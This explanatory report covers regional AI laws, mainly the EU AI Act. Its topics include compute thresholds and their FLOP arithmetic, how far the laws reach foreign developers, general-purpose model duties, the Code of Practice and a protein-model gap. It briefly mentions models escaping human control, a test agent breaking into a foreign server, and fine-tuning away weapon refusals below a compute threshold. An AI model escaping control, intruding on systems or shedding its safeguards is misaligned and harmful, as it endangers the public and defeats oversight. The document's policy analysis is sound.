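# Regional laws on frontier and general-purpose AI, and how far they reach across borders

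## What regional AI laws regulate, and the ways a law reaches beyond its territory

Regional AI laws are statutes in which one jurisdiction sets duties for companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence. The main ones are the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), South Korea's AI Basic Act, and the California, New York and Illinois statutes on frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time). Each law binds people and companies only where its legislature has authority, but a company can train a model in one country, rent computers in another and serve customers almost anywhere. Anyone who obtains a copy of the model can also run it wherever there is enough hardware. What a law regulates and whom it can bind therefore determine how much of the resulting risk one jurisdiction can address.

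### Models and systems

An AI model is a trained network. It consists of an architecture, which determines how the calculations are arranged, and parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training. An AI system is a model plus the interface and other parts that make it usable. For example, ChatGPT is a system that contains a GPT model. The AI Act makes the same distinction in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. Under *Recital 97*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

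The line between an AI model and an AI system is hard to apply in practice. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that most legal definitions derive from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, whose successive revisions made the boundary vaguer. The OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition of a system, but the AI Act uses a definition that closely follows the OECD's to allocate legal duties. The Act also defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" on its own.

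Whether a law targets a model or the system built on it can determine who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that parts of the system had elicited the output. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but the data may have remained embedded in the model.

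The AI Act assigns duties by role. *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name, for money or free. A deployer is anyone who uses a system professionally. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the example of a bank that screens job applicants with a CV-screening tool, where the bank is the deployer and the tool's developer is the provider. Many providers build their systems on a model that another company trained, so they depend on that company for information about it.

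### Regulating a use and regulating a capability

Legislators can choose which AI to regulate in two ways. One is by its use. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, or if it is a regulated product or a safety part of one. The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same model could therefore run software that ranks job applicants, which is high-risk, and software that plans holidays, which is not. Colorado's legislature also wrote a use-based law, aimed at systems that are a substantial factor in consequential decisions about matters such as housing, employment or lending.

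The other way is to regulate a model for what it can do, regardless of what its buyers want it for. EU law defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many products. The AI Act gives every provider of such a model some duties, and gives providers of the most capable models more. The dangers that concern the Commission include chemical and biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and models that escape human control. A law that covered only intended uses would miss these dangers, because no provider would list them in its instructions.

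Use-based rules have the advantage that officials can usually see how AI is used. A model's capabilities are harder to establish, especially before release. The European Commission's *Recital 111* acknowledges that a model's full capabilities may be better understood once it is on the market. Legislators needed a measure they could use earlier, so they chose the amount of computation used in training.

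### Training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs a developer uses to train a model. The AI Act counts the FLOPs used in the main training run, in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), and in generating synthetic training data.

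The JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's in-house research centre, presents two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text comes to 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, working at 40% of it for 70 days, also give about 2.4 × 10^25.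 Either way the result lies above the 10^25 at which EU law presumes a model to be among the most capable.

Laws use training compute as a threshold mainly because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Compute is also fairly easy to measure, and developers can tell before training that they will cross a threshold, because runs on this scale require planning and allocating computers in advance, as *Recital 112* notes (also on artificialintelligenceact.eu). A compute threshold also makes it clear which models are covered. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn (2026), two lawyers at the firm Cravath, criticize compute thresholds in *Beyond FLOPs* but accept that a qualitative test with many parts would leave companies too unsure whether the law covers them.

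They object that the number measures only one input to training. A developer can get similar ability from far fewer operations by improving the data or the architecture, or by using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. They cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute as an even more indirect one.

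Thresholds also don't account for what happens after training. A developer can often get better answers from a finished model by spending more compute on running it, which is called inference. For example, the model can reason at length, or the developer can sample many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches a duty to inference. It suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, but a gap that large would move a model from well above the EU's threshold to well below it. Fine-tuning adds to the difficulty because it typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

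Training compute works better as a first filter than as a final test, and the AI Act mostly treats it that way. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and a provider whose model is above it can argue that the model does not. The JRC lists verifying declared and undeclared training runs among the open challenges, so when the developer and its data centre are abroad, a regulator has to rely heavily on the developer's own figure or on outsiders' estimates.

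### Four grounds for binding a foreign company

Lawyers usually divide a state's jurisdiction into three powers: to prescribe, which means making law that applies to somebody; to adjudicate, which means applying that law through courts or tribunals; and to enforce, which means compelling people to comply (Ryngaert, 2021, *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*). States once legislated mainly for people, property and acts within their territory, but their laws now reach abroad more often. The United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) attributes this change partly to the growing number of multinational corporations. A state generally needs a genuine connection to whatever it regulates.

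If a hypothetical company, Norvane, trains a model in country A and serves customers in country B, country B might claim authority over the company on any of four grounds.

The simplest ground is establishment. A's law applies to Norvane at its headquarters, and if Norvane opens an office in B, B's law applies to it there much as it does to a local firm. The AI Act uses this ground for deployers, covering those established or located in the Union.

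Under *Article 2*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's text, the Act applies to providers that place a system or a general-purpose model on the Union market, even if they are based elsewhere and have no office there. Placing on the market means making the product available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts downloads, cloud services, integration into an application, and access through an API (a connection that lets customers' software query the model). Norvane might still be covered if it sells only to another company in A that then builds a product for B. The trade publication PPC Land reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, the original developer remains responsible for the model duties in such a chain unless it has explicitly excluded the Union market. Because the Act covers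 commercial supply, research and testing before release mostly fall outside it. Systems that serve exclusively military or national security purposes are also outside it.

Suppose next that Norvane offers no product in B. A bank in B sends it loan applications, and Norvane runs its system on its own computers in A and sends back only the credit scores. The AI Act applies to foreign providers and deployers of AI systems if somebody uses the output in the Union. The European Commission's *Recital 22* describes almost this arrangement and gives preventing circumvention of the Act as one reason for covering it.

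How far this ground extends is unsettled. Article 2 covers output that "is used" in the Union, while the recital refers more narrowly to output "intended to be used" there. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of organisations in four African countries, gives the example of a recruitment ranking produced in Johannesburg for an EU employer, and notes that the Act has no detailed test of when somebody in the Union "uses" an output. Incidental access, dashboards shared across a corporate group and human review are all doubtful cases. On human review, *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company could place a person between the system and the decision and then argue that the output is no longer the system's. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* argues that an output may still count as used if it informs the decision, and the recital's aim of preventing circumvention supports that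 reading. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the ground might even cover a system that a foreign company uses only internally, if staff in the EU use its output.

The broadest ground is effects. On this ground, B could apply its law to Norvane if software the company runs in A disabled B's payment network, even if Norvane had no office or customers in B. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary by American jurists, recognises a state's authority over foreign conduct that "has or is intended to have substantial effect within its territory". The classic cases come from competition law. In *Hartford Fire* in 1993, the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to reinsurance companies in Britain whose alleged conspiracy hurt insurers in the United States, although British regulators already supervised the reinsurers.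 The AI Act's scope article has no effects ground for companies, so a foreign developer that sells nothing in the Union and whose output nobody uses there stays outside the Act, even if its model does damage there.

Legal scholars disagree over whether international law requires a state to refrain from regulating when another state has a stronger interest. The third edition of the Restatement of US foreign relations law treated this requirement, known as reasonableness, as a rule of customary international law, but the fourth treats it only as a principle for interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that there is too little state practice to establish a customary rule, but would derive some limits from general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality. Under either view, legislatures have wide discretion to make rules that apply to foreigners.

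### Making a rule and enforcing it

Enforcement is much more limited. Officials from B cannot search Norvane's offices in A or seize its servers there without A's consent. They need leverage in B, such as a subsidiary, a bank account, or customers Norvane does not want to lose. Italy could make OpenAI change its disclosures because it could keep ChatGPT out of the Italian market. To create a point of contact, the EU requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing a model on the market.

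Where a company has no such stake, the rule may have little force. *Red Teaming AI Policy* reports that lawyers in Italy and South Korea lacked the leverage to make US-hosted sites take down their citizens' content. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, is a middle case. Sun and colleagues report that it could no longer operate in the EU, Canada or Australia, but regulators there did not end its business in most of the United States. Firms sometimes choose to apply one region's rules everywhere because a single standard is cheaper, a pattern known as the Brussels effect.

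### Four routes by which a risk crosses a border

AI risks reach a country in different ways, and the grounds above fit some of them much better than others.

- A foreign company sells a product here. A hospital in B buys a diagnostic system from a developer in A, and the system misses tumours. The developer wants to keep selling, so B has both a ground for its rule and a means of enforcing it.
- A foreign system acts here over the network, though nobody offers it here. An AI agent that a company is testing in A breaks into a server in B. B can invoke the effects of the conduct if its law includes that ground, but it may have no hold on the company.
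- Copied weights arrive. A criminal in B downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and uses it for fraud from a computer at home. B can prosecute the criminal, while the developer in A can no longer withdraw the copy.
- A disaster abroad spreads. Someone in A uses a model to help design a pathogen, and travellers carry the infection to B. The model and its user never had any contact with B, so B's AI law had nothing to act on beforehand.

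### Why the laws start in stages

A statute of this kind rarely takes full effect on one day. It becomes part of the law when it enters into force, but each duty binds only from its application date, and these dates can differ within the same statute. The Commission calls the interval between entry into force and application a transitional period. Enforcement begins when an authority may use its powers to investigate and punish, which can be later still. For example, the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them.

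Part of the reason is technical. A statute may require a high-risk system to be accurate and robust without specifying how accurate, or by what test. Standards bodies supply that detail, and a provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply. Without standards, firms have to guess what will satisfy the regulator, and the regulator has no agreed test to apply. Governments also have to appoint authorities and hire people who can assess a model. Companies need time to document products designed before the rules existed, and legislators often give products already on the market longer to comply than new ones. The Commission also says a gradual start lets it learn from the first rules before the later ones apply.

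When a law delays its duties, companies can lawfully sell systems that do not meet them in the meantime, and a compute threshold set at the start can be out of date by the time anyone enforces it. Preparations can also fall behind schedule. In the EU, both the standards for high-risk systems and the national authorities meant to supervise those systems ran late, and the Commission responded by proposing to move the start dates.

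## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, as originally scheduled, although the EU postponed its high-risk rules. Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act contain the general-purpose rules, which bind the developer of the model itself. Because the Commission alone enforces them, a developer in California or Hangzhou faces one regulator instead of 27 national ones. The developer must determine whether its model is general-purpose and then whether it carries systemic risk, since nearly all the safety duties apply only to systemic-risk models.

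### What counts as a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and that other developers can build into a variety of systems or applications. How the provider supplies the model doesn't matter. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A company can't easily apply this definition to its own model because the Act doesn't define generality or specify how many tasks make a wide range.

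The recitals give a little guidance on which models count as general-purpose. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters should count if it was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting hidden parts of the data without human-added labels. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example, since they can produce text, audio, images or video for many purposes.

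The European Commission turned this into a rule of thumb in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose training compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure, though it may add benchmarks later.

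The Commission based the 10^23 FLOP threshold on eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters each, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its earlier examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that might be.

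The condition about output matters as much as the compute threshold. The European Commission reasons that a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities. A weather model therefore fails the test even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A speech-transcription model trained with the same amount of compute passes because it produces text, but the Commission still wouldn't treat it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can qualify if it is unusually general.

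The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that departs from them takes the risk that the Court would agree with the Commission.

### The presumption of systemic risk

A general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to have them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the size of the model and its training data, the kinds of input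 and output it handles, its benchmark results and its number of users.

The guidelines specify which compute counts toward the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Compute used to generate synthetic data, including data the provider discards, counts unless the data is publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The provider can exclude compute used for safety evaluations, failed experiments, and training auxiliary models that only score the main model's answers.

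A provider can also leave out the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. If one company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model, and another uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model on its outputs, the smaller model stays below the threshold for the presumption, however close its abilities come to the parent's. The Commission could still designate the smaller model, but it would have to identify it first.

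A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of knowing that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, so the notice can fall due before the model is finished. This is one of the few ways the Act affects foreign developers during training. The provider reports its estimate to two significant figures and explains its method. An error of up to 30% is acceptable, so a provider that reports 9.0 × 10^24 in good faith might have used almost 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

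The provider can use its notification to argue that the model should not be in the class. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

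The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument against classification, because it considers that a dangerous model with good protections still poses systemic risks that the provider has to keep managing. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue instead that high capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification under Article 51, so a model with near-perfect guardrails might fall outside it. The Commission's reading seems safer for regulation, because guardrails can fail or be removed, and a provider whose model escaped classification because of its guardrails would no longer have the duty to keep testing them.

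Neither threshold had changed by the end of July 2026. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still has 10^25 in Article 51, although the Commission may amend the figure and must do so when technology requires it. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives 10^23 as the indicative threshold for general-purpose models. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026, but the rules it describes match the Commission's document of 18 July 2025.

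### A worked example

Suppose that Norvane, the hypothetical developer in country A, trains a language model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and plans to sell access to it in the EU. The rule of thumb gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is 360 times the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model and 3.6 times the threshold for systemic risk, so the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. Even with the permitted error of 30%, the lower figure would be about 2.5 × 10^25, still above the systemic-risk threshold.

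The formula assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. If 40 billion of Norvane's 400 billion parameters were active for each token, the same training run would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would not apply. Two models advertised as having 400 billion parameters can therefore fall on different sides of the threshold.

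If Norvane's model is dense, the company could still try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission assesses high-impact capabilities by comparing a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and takes into account how far the compute exceeds the threshold. As the largest training runs grow, it becomes easier to argue that a model at 3.6 × 10^25 is not among the most advanced, even though the statutory threshold doesn't change.

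Suppose a software company in Lyon takes Norvane's model and trains it further. Under the Commission's indicative rule, the company becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

| What the modifier knows about the original model | Compute above which it becomes a provider |
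| --- | --- |
| Its compute was 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute unknown, but the model carries systemic risk | about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Compute unknown, and the model does not carry systemic risk | about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The Lyon company would have to train the whole model on about 5 trillion more tokens to reach 1.2 × 10^25. Typical fine-tuning takes less than 1% of the original compute, which here means fewer than 150 billion tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications now meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Under the fallback, a company that can't find out how much compute Norvane used meets the criterion after about 1.4 trillion tokens, so Norvane's customers have a reason to ask for the figure.

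If the Lyon company became a provider, it would have all the duties that apply to providers of systemic-risk models, including notification. A company that modifies a general-purpose model without systemic risk only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them.

Under the principle behind the one-third rule, the Commission treats a modifier as a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Someone who fine-tunes a model until it stops refusing to help with weapons might fit that description while using far less compute than the one-third threshold. But the Commission also says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it equates with meeting the one-third criterion. A company that removed safeguards this way could reasonably believe that it had no obligations under these articles.

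### The duties of every provider

Article 53 gives the provider of any general-purpose model four main duties:

- Keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and give it to the AI Office on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must identify and respect the reservations by which rights holders keep their works out of text and data mining.
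- Publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

The technical file covers the model's architecture, its data, and the computing resources and energy used to train it. The information for companies that build on the model includes acceptable uses, technical requirements for integration, and where the training data came from. A firm that sells CV-screening software built on someone else's model would need this information to document its own high-risk system. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from both documentation duties.

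Article 53 requires providers to give others information, but it does not require them to make their models safer. A company could comply fully while releasing a model that helps with cyberattacks, as long as the model is not in the systemic-risk class.

Under Article 54, the authorised representative of a non-EU provider must verify that the provider has drawn up the documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and cooperate with the AI Office. If it has reason to believe the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. This gives the regulator a contact who must report suspected breaches, but no direct control over the model, because the weights, computers and engineers all stay abroad.

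### The extra duties for systemic-risk models

Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm. The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level from the model's development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware that holds it from attack.

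The European Commission expects this work to continue for as long as the model exists. It counts a model's life from the start of the large pre-training run and treats the provider's later versions as the same model, so the provider can't argue that an updated version is a new product with its own timetable. The Commission expects providers to take some measures continuously and more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

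These duties apply only to models on the Union market, but the Commission interprets that broadly. It counts a model that a company uses only internally if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the Union. A foreign developer would probably still have no duties for its strongest model if it used the model only for its own research and sold nothing that relied on it.

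### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 leave much of the detail open. For example, Article 55 requires evaluation under "standardised protocols", but the Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators are still developing their methods, which may be inconsistent. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out specific measures that providers can take. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for systemic-risk models.

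In the copyright chapter, signatories promise, among other things, that their web crawlers will obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should not access. In the safety and security chapter, they agree to write a framework for judging whether a risk is acceptable, and to report to the AI Office on each model they place on the market.

The Code also narrows down what providers have to look for. It names four systemic risks that every signatory to the safety and security chapter must examine:

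- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

Hacker and colleagues describe this list as a compromise, reached after a dispute over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms such as discrimination. The Code includes risks to fundamental rights as a general category, which providers must consider when they look for further risks. But discrimination isn't on the list, and Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies will look hard for unlisted risks. The choice of list is less of a problem for dangers that cross borders, since the ones most likely to do so are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are all listed.

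The Code is voluntary, and signing it does not prove compliance. It is a way to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards exist. Article 53 reserves the presumption of conformity for those standards, although Hacker and colleagues write that signatories of the Code benefit from it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) makes the same distinction as Article 53 between the Code and harmonised standards.

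Signing the Code has practical advantages. The European Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce a signatory's fine because of commitments it has carried out. A provider that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its measures one by one with those in the Code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A provider that opts out of one chapter loses these benefits only for the duties in that chapter.

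The Commission's list of signatories to the Code in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but none of the large Chinese developers. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

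Meta and the Chinese developers have the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as other providers if they place models on the Union market. But the AI Office has no agreed set of measures to check them against, so it has to do more of the assessment itself, which is harder when a company has little presence in Europe.

### A protein model outside the definition

The Commission's test works well for chatbots, but some models with dangerous abilities don't produce language. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a family of biological models made by EvolutionaryScale. A user gives ESM3 partial information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and function, and the model fills in the rest, which makes it possible to design new proteins. In the best-known demonstration, described in *Simulating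 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) used it to create a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% identical to that of the nearest known one.

The same ability could help someone design a biological weapon. Qureshi and colleagues divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 might make four of them easier: design, building, learning from tests, and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and based on the model's documentation, and that the seven steps simplify real obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access.

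Other researchers they cite think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. EvolutionaryScale also removed viral data from the open version's training set, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. That probably makes the model less useful for designing viruses, although anyone with the weights can train it further. The evidence that ESM3 is dangerous is therefore fairly weak, but the legal argument doesn't depend on it, because the same definition would apply to a much more capable protein model.

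ESM3 clearly meets the last condition of Article 3(63), since other software can use its output. Whether it has "significant generality" is uncertain. It performs many tasks, such as predicting structures and designing sequences, but all of them concern proteins, and the Act doesn't settle whether generality within one field is enough. Recital 98 supports including ESM3, because even the smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters. Recital 99 weighs against including it, because the recital refers to text, audio, images and video.

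Under the guidelines, ESM3 falls outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model because it does not generate human language or make images or videos from text. The Commission's examples of models outside the definition also include those built specifically to model "physical systems", which is close to what ESM3 does.

This matters because only a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. The legislature clearly had biological dangers in mind, since Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development and Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the kinds of input and output to consider when designating a model. But the Commission can't use Annex XIII on a model that isn't general-purpose.

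The compute figures need a correction. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the training compute of the smallest ESM3 model, and conclude that even this one is ten times over the Commission's line. Hayes and colleagues, whom they cite for the figure, report it for the largest model, which has 98 billion parameters. For the small model, the rule of thumb gives

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

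for one pass through the 771 billion training tokens. It would take more than 15 passes to reach 10^23, and the same arithmetic suggests that the largest model made only two or three.

The correction widens the gap. The largest model meets the compute condition and fails only the language condition, but users can reach it only through an API with safety filters. The small model, which anyone can download, almost certainly fails both conditions. Rewriting the language condition would therefore not be enough to bring the small model under the rules. The Commission would also have to accept that a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be general-purpose because of its abilities in one field.

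Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could read Article 3(63) broadly and designate ESM3 straight away, or revise its guidelines to recognise generality within a specialised field. The legislature could also amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. Other laws might help too, such as the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. They prefer designation together with new guidelines, because this is quicker than legislation. But amendment looks sounder, because stretching "general-purpose" to include a protein model would also bring in many harmless scientific models, whose providers would have to produce documentation and copyright policies for no safety benefit.

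### Systemic risk and the Union market

Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale along the value chain, and have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from how widely the model is used, or from harm to people's health, safety or basic rights, to public security, or to society at large.

Hacker and colleagues criticise the link to the market because mass discrimination or the erosion of democratic debate can do great damage without an obvious economic effect. They note that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also deals with systemic risks and rests on the same article of the EU treaties, but doesn't require a link to the market. They would interpret "Union market" broadly, as a market that the law constructs and that includes the protection of rights. The Act's wording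 partly supports this reading, because it treats harm to fundamental rights as one way of affecting the market, but they accept that the wording isn't conclusive.

If a model sold in Europe helped somebody attack a power grid in Brazil, the harm would count under Article 3(65) only so far as it also affected the Union. Article 55 likewise asks providers to assess risks at Union level. This limit may make little difference in practice, because a test of whether a model can help attack a power grid has the same result wherever the grid is. People outside the EU can benefit from safeguards that a provider adds for the EU, but the Act does not guarantee this, since a provider could comply while keeping the safeguards only in its European service.

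Hacker and colleagues also object to the comparison with the "most advanced" models. On the reading they think prevails, a risk is systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. But older or smaller models can also do serious harm. Their examples include image generators well short of the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures.

They add that a model could leave the class simply because better ones have appeared. The Commission's guidelines reduce this problem by making the comparison at the time of notification. But two equally capable models could then be treated differently because one was finished two years after the other. By that time more people may be able to run such a model, so the later one is not obviously safer.

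### The case for a bright line

A simple numerical threshold is still useful because developers can apply it themselves before training. This helps especially when the developer is abroad and the regulator can't easily inspect anything. Judging danger qualitatively would require testing the finished model, and companies and officials would disagree about the results.

Hacker and colleagues agree that legislators may limit the heavier duties to models above some threshold to spare small companies, provide clarity, or concentrate enforcement where serious risks are most likely. They suggest that the Act should say openly that the threshold is a choice about which models to cover, and define systemic risk separately. The Act would then no longer imply that a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP poses no systemic risk while one trained with 1.1 × 10^25 does.

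Letting the Commission designate biological models directly seems right, and it would have little downside. Any clear threshold will miss some dangerous models, so the regulator needs to be able to add them individually. The Act already allows this for language models through designation, but its definition of general-purpose AI is an obstacle for biological models. Direct designation would close that gap without leaving every developer unsure of its position.

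Designation has a practical weakness, however. The duty to notify starts at 10^25 FLOP, so a foreign developer that builds an unusually capable model below that threshold does not have to tell the Commission. The Commission would have to find out from the scientific panel, published research, or the model's behavior after release.

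## The European Union's rules for high-risk systems and their postponed start dates

A company that builds a product on somebody else's general-purpose model usually has no duties under the AI Act's rules for models. Its main duties come from Chapter III, which covers high-risk systems and depends on what a system is for. Chapter III will apply to software that ranks job applicants or helps diagnose cancer, wherever the developer is based, but its main duties haven't started. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that and moved the date to December 2027.

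### Two ways into the high-risk category

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Article 6(1) covers products that the EU already regulates for safety. A system is high-risk under this article if it is a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by an independent body before sale. Section A of Annex I lists laws on goods including medical devices, lifts, toys and pressure equipment. Software that looks for tumours in scans is usually a medical device itself, while software that keeps a lift from moving with its doors open is a safety component.

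Section B of the AI Act's Annex I lists laws on cars, trains, aircraft and marine equipment, among others. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to those products, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes technical rules under those laws.

The Digital Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component" because the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. A system that only shortens the wait for a lift is now outside the high-risk class, unless its failure would endanger somebody. The provider decides what its system is intended to do, but the failure test depends on what would actually happen, so the provider can't avoid it just by wording the manual carefully.

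Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its intended use is in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics, such as remote facial recognition and emotion recognition
- critical infrastructure, where the system is a safety component in road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity
- education, including admissions, marking and the monitoring of exams
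- employment, including recruitment, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of workers
- essential services, such as public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

The Commission can add uses within these areas if they are at least as risky as the existing ones, but adding a ninth area would take new legislation.

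Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, leaves out some of the dangers most likely to cross a border. It covers AI that a grid operator installs to keep its network safe, but not an AI agent that someone abroad uses to attack the grid. For such attacks, the Act relies on the duties it places on model providers.

### The exception for minor tasks

Article 6(3) takes some Annex III systems back out of the class. A system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it has no material influence on the decision. The provider can rely on this only if the system is intended for one of four purposes:

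- to perform a narrow procedural task
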